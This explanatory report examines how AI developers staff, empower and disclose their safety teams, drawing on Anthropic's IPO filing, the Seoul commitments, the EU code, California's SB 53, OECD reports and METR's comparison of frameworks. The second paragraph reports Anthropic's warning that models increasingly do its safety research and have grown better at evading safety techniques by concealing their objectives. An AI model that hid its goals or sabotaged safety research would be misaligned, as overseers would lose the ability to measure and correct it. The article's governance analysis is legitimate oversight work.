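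Liability also shapes what a company writes. A prospectus tends to pair each promise with a warning, because investors who were warned have weaker grounds to sue. In its IPO filing, Anthropic set out its purpose of benefiting humanity and then wrote "we cannot assure you" that it would achieve it, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) noted. It acknowledged that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reported a warning that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Such warnings are partly standard defensive drafting, though few companies would want to include the last one without a reason.

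In a warning relevant to staffing, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A model that misbehaved in that role could undermine the work meant to catch the misbehaviour. The company added that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

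In the amended filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was automating evaluations and safety audits, and that since April 2026 the value of the company's internal Claude use, at list prices, had exceeded its monthly personnel expenses excluding stock-based pay. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, also quotes the company's belief that "investments in safety techniques" would keep the risks of AI-built AI manageable. Headcount is becoming a less accurate description of a company like this, because fifty people directing hundreds of software agents might do more safety research than five hundred people did before. They would also need someone to check the agents, which is the part of the work that requires people.

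### Who could overrule whom

Anthropic's legal structure determines who has final say over a release. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint four of the seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A board with a majority appointed by the trust could support a safety team against the chief executive.

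The founders have ways to get round the trust. They control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and if all seven agree, they and a majority of the voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing the same way and thought the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

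Anthropic gives its employees an unusual amount of formal influence through a class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters. Ordinary safety staff at other companies have no such votes. But the votes belong to all Anthropic employees, most of whom do not work on safety. NPR put their combined equity at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, so a delayed release could cost many of them a lot of money.

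The Free Press Journal, citing other outlets, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei feared large payouts would make it harder to keep staff committed to the mission. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

### Jacob Coxon and the company's reply

In the best-known departure of 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns. NDTV reported at the time that resigning before his equity vested cost him money, and that he warned AI could kill all humans. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 demonstrators who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones without human help.

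Jan Leike had left OpenAI over priorities and resources, but Coxon, according to Nolan, thought it was reckless for Anthropic to keep developing advanced AI at all. A larger safety team or a stronger complaints channel would not have resolved that objection. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about whether safety staff had enough people or authority. It more strongly suggests that an employee who thinks the whole company should stop has no internal route likely to succeed.

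Three other former employees and two people familiar with the company spoke more directly to the question of influence, telling Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Their evidence concerns a change in culture, since the passages she published on this do not describe a closed team or a refused request. Most employees have been at the company for less than two years, which makes the claim plausible.

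During the offering, Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what a company can say while it sells shares. After the listing, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson gave no figure for safety staff and no example of a release that those staff had stopped.

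Some current employees share the concern of those who left about the pace of development. Anthropic wrote in its August post that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing across the industry. It did not say how many had signed or which teams they came from.

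## What regulators and outside assessors ask about safety staff

US securities rules required Anthropic to state how many people it employs, but not how many work on safety. The main AI pledges and rules don't require a count of safety staff either. Since 2024, governments have mostly asked companies who is responsible for managing severe risks and how they supervise those people. Outside researchers then grade the answers, usually by reading the same published documents.

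### Seoul, Brussels and California

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the sixth commitment, they agreed to keep reviewing their internal governance, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out the first five, which concern assessing risks and keeping them below thresholds (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

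Resources are easier to measure than the "empowering" of teams that companies had promised the White House a year earlier. But the drafters did not say who judges whether resources are sufficient, and the amount needed depends on what each company plans to do. A company that promises expert review of every model needs more people than one that promises a few automated tests. OpenAI accepted the pledge in the month it broke up its Superalignment team, whose members had complained of too little computing power. Since OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, it could still maintain that its resources were sufficient.

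The signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers that had done so, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six original signatories not on METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. The other two developers on METR's list, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the first 16.

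The European Union gave more detail in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.1, signatories "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risks, the code's term for severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code separates four jobs: overseeing the company's risk processes, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or a similar body that the risk processes are adequate. A company might give these jobs to a board committee, a vice president, a risk team and its internal auditors.

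The separation matters because the person who manages a risk shouldn't be the only one who reports on how well it is managed. The code lists internal and external auditors among the people who can hold these jobs, but only "if available", so it is unclear whether a company without auditors has to find some. The code also covers resources for the people responsible, but it does not set a minimum number of staff.

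In Measure 8.3, signatories promise a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". This promise is about how staff behave, which job titles do not show and which is very hard to check from outside.

Signatories give the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. At least once a year after putting a model on the market, they must assess whether they have followed the framework. AI Office officials are therefore better placed than outside researchers to ask whether the people named in a framework did their jobs.

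In California, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "instituting internal governance practices". This wording is vaguer than the EU's four jobs, and a company could probably satisfy it by describing a committee. The law also requires companies to review the framework every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

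That rule might lead a cautious lawyer to conclude that it is safer for a company to name no safety team at all, an effect that may be unintended. If a company's framework gives a named safety team a role in approving models, and the company then closes the team, it would probably have to publish a revised framework and give a reason. Meta had no such duty under its 2023 policy for the UK government, whose sentence about the Responsible AI Team went out of date within three weeks.

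SB 53 also protects "covered employees", whom it defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies must give these employees clear notice of their rights. A company that notifies them individually would first have to list its safety staff according to the legal definition. It could instead notify all its employees, and the law does not require it to publish how many covered employees it has.

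| Scheme | What it covers about people | What the public sees | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (voluntary) | Roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | The framework, if the company publishes one | Outsiders who read the frameworks |
| OECD reporting framework, February 2025 (voluntary) | Governance and staff training, in the company's own words | The company's report | OECD analysts and other readers, by comparing reports |
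| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Four responsibilities for managing risk, the resources for them, and risk culture | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office, which receives the full framework |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Internal governance practices, and protection for employees who report dangers | The framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | State officials, and employees who report dangers |

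None of these schemes asks for a headcount. Companies could easily inflate one, as Microsoft's count of full-time and part-time staff suggests, and a fixed minimum would make little sense for companies of such different sizes. But regulators could ask for full-time equivalents using their own definition, which would make the figure much harder to inflate.

### The OECD questionnaire

The OECD's scheme differs from the others because every company answers the same questions. Companies submit their answers through the OECD's website, which publishes them. The scheme began in February 2025, and OECD analysts examined 25 reports from the first round.

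The first section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks how a company defines risks, how it finds and evaluates them, how it tests a system before moving it beyond development, and whether it uses incident reports. Some questions need only a yes or no, and Microsoft answered the one on incident reports with just "yes". The section's questions are about practices, so a company can answer them without saying how many people do the work.

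Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, submitted in April 2025, describes how the risk of a product affects who tests it. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, attacks the models and products that the company designates as high risk. For the rest, the team that built the product generally does its own manual red teaming, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch. The high-risk designation therefore determines whether independent specialists attack a product, but this part of the report does not identify who makes that decision.

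Microsoft's independent team ran 67 operations in 2024, a year with 1,300 release cases. If each operation had covered one case, the team would have tested about 5 per cent of them. The real share could be higher, because an operation on one model may cover dozens of products built on it. Still, developers probably tested most products themselves before the final review.

Microsoft also described how software does part of the evaluators' work. One AI model plays a hostile user, and another judges the replies using instructions that human experts wrote. Staff then compare the judge's labels with human labels and correct the instructions. This lets a small group test far more conversations than it could read, provided it has time to check the judge. Microsoft also uses outside vendors where its processes need "additional scale or specific expertise".

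Amazon's submission describes its teams' duties but not their size. The specialists Microsoft describes in most detail attack its own systems, while those Amazon describes in most detail watch for abuse by customers. This difference partly reflects what each company chose to describe, and it does not show which company puts more effort into either task.

The OECD announced version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026, at an event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris (OECD, 2026). It called the new version "streamlined" and aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized firms. One person may do all of the safety work in a small firm, so detailed questions about teams would be a burden. A shorter form will probably provide less information about the largest developers, unless they choose to write more than it requires.

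Annual reports would help readers more. OECD (2026) invited companies to update their reports every year and set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next review. If Microsoft and Amazon answer the same questions each year, readers can see when a team disappears from the answers or loses a duty. But updating is voluntary, so a company that has just closed a team can leave its old report in place.

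### Whom the companies name

The safety frameworks contain more information about decisions than the OECD returns do. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that accountability provisions were one of only three elements that every company included. METR checked whether each element was present, but the passages it quotes vary greatly in how precisely they identify the people responsible.

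| Company | Who does the work or keeps watch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Evaluation team, which reports results above a threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leadership, which approves safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision" |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer |
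| Cohere | Not named | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| G42 | Board of four officials: chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk, general counsel | The same board for oversight; an executive committee for changes to the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
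| Magic | Engineering team; an appointed employee reports to the board each quarter | Board, for changes to the thresholds |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed | "A leadership team" |
| Microsoft | Not named | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Naver | A centre that brings teams together; a risk working group | Board or its risk committee |
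| NVIDIA | Separate risk teams with authority to intervene | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| xAI | "Risk owners" | Not stated |

In this table, "not named" and "not stated" mean that the information is missing from the passages METR quotes on accountability and on updating the frameworks. A company's other documents may include some of it.

Smaller developers often describe their safety staff more specifically. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, names four posts, three of them outside the teams that build its models. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, goes further and gives the final decision to one person, its chief scientist. That makes it clear whom to hold accountable, but a chief scientist also leads the research that produces the models. Under the EU code's division of responsibilities, someone else would normally check the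 chief scientist's decision.

Amazon's framework makes the development team responsible for safeguards, but senior leaders have to approve them before deployment. The executive who runs model development, the security chief and the lawyers receive the report on dangerous results at the same time. Amazon doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

Microsoft's transparency reports do not specify who decides when experts and product teams cannot agree. For the company's most capable models, the framework assigns the decision to executive officers or their delegates, who approve or refuse a recommendation from staff. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The word "delegates" slightly weakens the claim that executives decide, since readers cannot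 tell how far down the company the decision may be delegated.

OpenAI describes the role of its Safety Advisory Group in two ways. One passage says employees may ask for a summary of the group's "recommendations", while another says the group weighs expert opinions in "making its decision on the safety of a deployment". Staff who make decisions have much more power than staff who make recommendations. OpenAI's later account of its reviews, in which the group "may" review determinations, did not clarify which the group does.

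NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for training AI, writes that separate risk teams have the power and knowledge to step in on development schedules, launches and company strategy. Taken literally, this is more power than any other company in the table gives its safety staff. But NVIDIA does not name the teams, say who leads them or describe a launch they changed.

Google DeepMind's framework is an example of a company adopting official wording without adding detail about people. The EU code requires signatories to reassess their framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Google DeepMind promises an update on nearly the same terms. The code leaves the details of who reviews the result to each company, and Google DeepMind wrote only that the appropriate bodies would review it.

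### xAI's risk owners

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, shows how little a company needs to write about staff to satisfy these schemes. It accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024 and later published a Risk Management Framework. To foster accountability, it wrote, "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", who are responsible for proactively reducing the risks the company has identified.

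Large companies have assigned risk owners in finance and engineering for decades, because a risk that everyone is responsible for often gets nobody's attention. The arrangement works when the owner has time, a budget and the authority to interrupt other people's work, but the passage mentions none of these. It also doesn't give the number of owners or their place in the company. The framework discusses two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, so the description could fit either two employees with one category each or a department of a hundred.

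xAI's framework is also vague about emergencies. If the company learns of an imminent and significantly harmful event, it "may" notify the police, block accounts or shut a system down until it has a more targeted response. The framework does not say which employee can order the shutdown. In 2023, the UK government suggested that companies settle such approvals in advance, because they have little time during an emergency to work out who is in charge.

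According to METR's comparison, xAI's framework contains six of the nine common elements. It covers conditions for stopping deployment but not development, and it lacks the common provisions on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests and on how often to test. METR also notes that xAI, unlike most developers, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Benchmarks suit a company with few safety staff because software can run them and the results don't depend on a panel of experts. They are also easier for outsiders to repeat. A small staff would struggle more with dangers that no benchmark yet covers.

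The Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies had carried out the Seoul commitments. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI and publishes an AI Safety Index of the leading developers.

| Company | Signed | Framework, as the institute described it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published and substantially implemented, according to the company |
| xAI | Yes | Published and substantially implemented, according to the company |
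| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
| DeepSeek | No | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None listed |

xAI thus shares the best rating with Anthropic and ranks above OpenAI, whose framework contains all nine of METR's elements. Two features of the comparison help to explain this. The institute took the rating from xAI's own answer to a survey, so a company that answered cautiously could look worse than one that answered confidently. "Substantially implemented" also measures how much of a framework is in operation, and a company can put a short framework into practice more easily than a long one. The rating is therefore compatible with a much smaller safety effort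 at xAI than at OpenAI, though it does not show that xAI's effort is smaller.

The comparison covers who signed, who published and how far each company had got, but not staff numbers. Whether a company counts as having published a framework can also depend on the assessor. The institute recorded a published framework for Z.ai, but METR did not include the company among its twelve. They may have looked at different times or set different standards for what counts as a framework.

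### Scoring the promise to empower teams

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to test a promise about safety staff. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

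The study used only what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024. It excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company could control its score by deciding what to disclose. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Some of the study's totals contain errors. For example, the text gives Microsoft 83 per cent, but the item-by-item table supports 22 points out of 30, or 73 per cent.

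Companies did badly on "Empower trust and safety teams". The reasons the scorers gave are more informative than the marks.

| Company | What the scorers found | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Trust and Safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launch | Yes |
| Inflection | Safety team may block malicious actors and put safeguards in place | Yes |
| Salesforce | Paid for user research staff to focus on trust and responsible AI | Yes in the appendix, no in the main text |
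| Amazon | Trains employees on fairness, privacy and explaining models | No |
| Anthropic | Speeding up safety work is a company-wide goal | No |
| Apple | Has a Responsible AI team, with no further detail | No |
| Meta | Supports teams that build safety tools | No |
| Microsoft | Has a Responsible AI Council | No |
| OpenAI | Formed a Safety and Security Committee, with no mention of a trust and safety team | No |

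The scorers treated a named team with a specific power as good evidence, and a committee or a training course as poor evidence, which is a sensible reading of "empower". The two companies that passed did so because their documents described what a particular team had the power to do.

Google earned the point for reviews that had belonged to its Responsible Innovation team until January 2024, when the company moved most of that team into trust and safety. The move probably helped Google, because the reviewers then worked in a team with the name the commitment used. OpenAI lost the point partly because the scorers found no trust and safety team in the document they cited, although the company had safety teams in 2024.

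Microsoft's failure is more surprising because the scorers cited its May 2023 post, which contains the company's first count of responsible AI staff. Adequate resources were one way to earn the point, and this was the most detailed staffing figure any of the companies had published at that time, yet the scorers mentioned only the council. In the appendix, they credited Salesforce, a business software company, for funding staff without giving a number. Salesforce's overall mark for that commitment, three out of four, matches the main text, so the appendix entry is probably left over from an earlier round. Still, the contrast suggests that the scorers had not settled how much weight to give a headcount.

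Inflection passed on the basis of its October 2023 policy for the UK government. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off date for evidence. The authority described in the policy may still have existed, but most of the people who held it had left, and an assessment based only on company documents would not detect this.

The scorers also credited a company for constructive steps "even if companies simultaneously demonstrated contravening behavior". Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platform prevents some detection of abuse. Under this rule, a company that publicly gave one safety team a veto and closed two others would still pass. The scorers' search also favored the companies, because they asked an AI search service what each company had done since 2023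 that might fit the indicator, but not what it had stopped doing.

This was a reasonable way to compare 16 companies fairly, and it follows from the aim of judging companies by their own disclosures. However, earning the point shows only that a company described an empowered team at some point in time. OpenAI ranked first overall without earning it, because a single indicator is worth only 3.3 per cent of the total. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, but Google was the only one of them to earn the point.

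Journalists can handle conflicting evidence more easily. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had kept them, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, companies had made progress on technical measures such as red teaming and watermarks and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her approach allowed for outside comment, but it also began with the companies' own answers.

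Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write precise commitments, fit them to each company's role, and include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. For safety staff, a precise commitment would specify what evidence shows that a team has power. A company could, for example, list the decisions that require the team's approval and publish how many times the team withheld it, without naming the products.

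### What safety staff may report

Documents show so little about refusals and shortages that staff are the most likely to reveal them. Of the schemes, SB 53 relies on staff most directly. A developer may not use a rule or contract to stop a covered employee from telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a serious danger, and may not punish the employee for doing so. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company.

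The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has broken the law. A researcher who thinks that a team of ten needs thirty people to test the next model properly would probably not qualify on that basis alone, because the danger is not yet specific. The researcher might qualify once the company was about to release a model with known dangerous abilities that nobody had tested.

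The law also protects employees only when they report through certain channels. The Superalignment researchers who felt they had too few chips complained to a journalist, and a covered employee who did the same today would be outside those channels. The limit has a purpose, since publicizing security weaknesses can be dangerous. But it also leaves complaints about resources, which are often less sensitive, least protected when employees make them publicly.

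Anthropic's earlier policy was broader on this point. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let people disclose the existence of any such clause it did use. Both commitments address the problem OpenAI's exit agreements had caused. But a company can change its own policy more easily than it can change the law, and Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026.

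Some companies also share safety findings more widely, so more employees can notice a problem. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, except for highly sensitive material. Under version 2.2, Anthropic shared summaries of its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards with its regular staff, and a fuller version with a smaller group. An engineer who is not on any safety team can then compare the results with what the company did, and may be the first to see that a warning had no effect. Neither a headcount of safety staff nor a framework's list of responsible officials would include that engineer.
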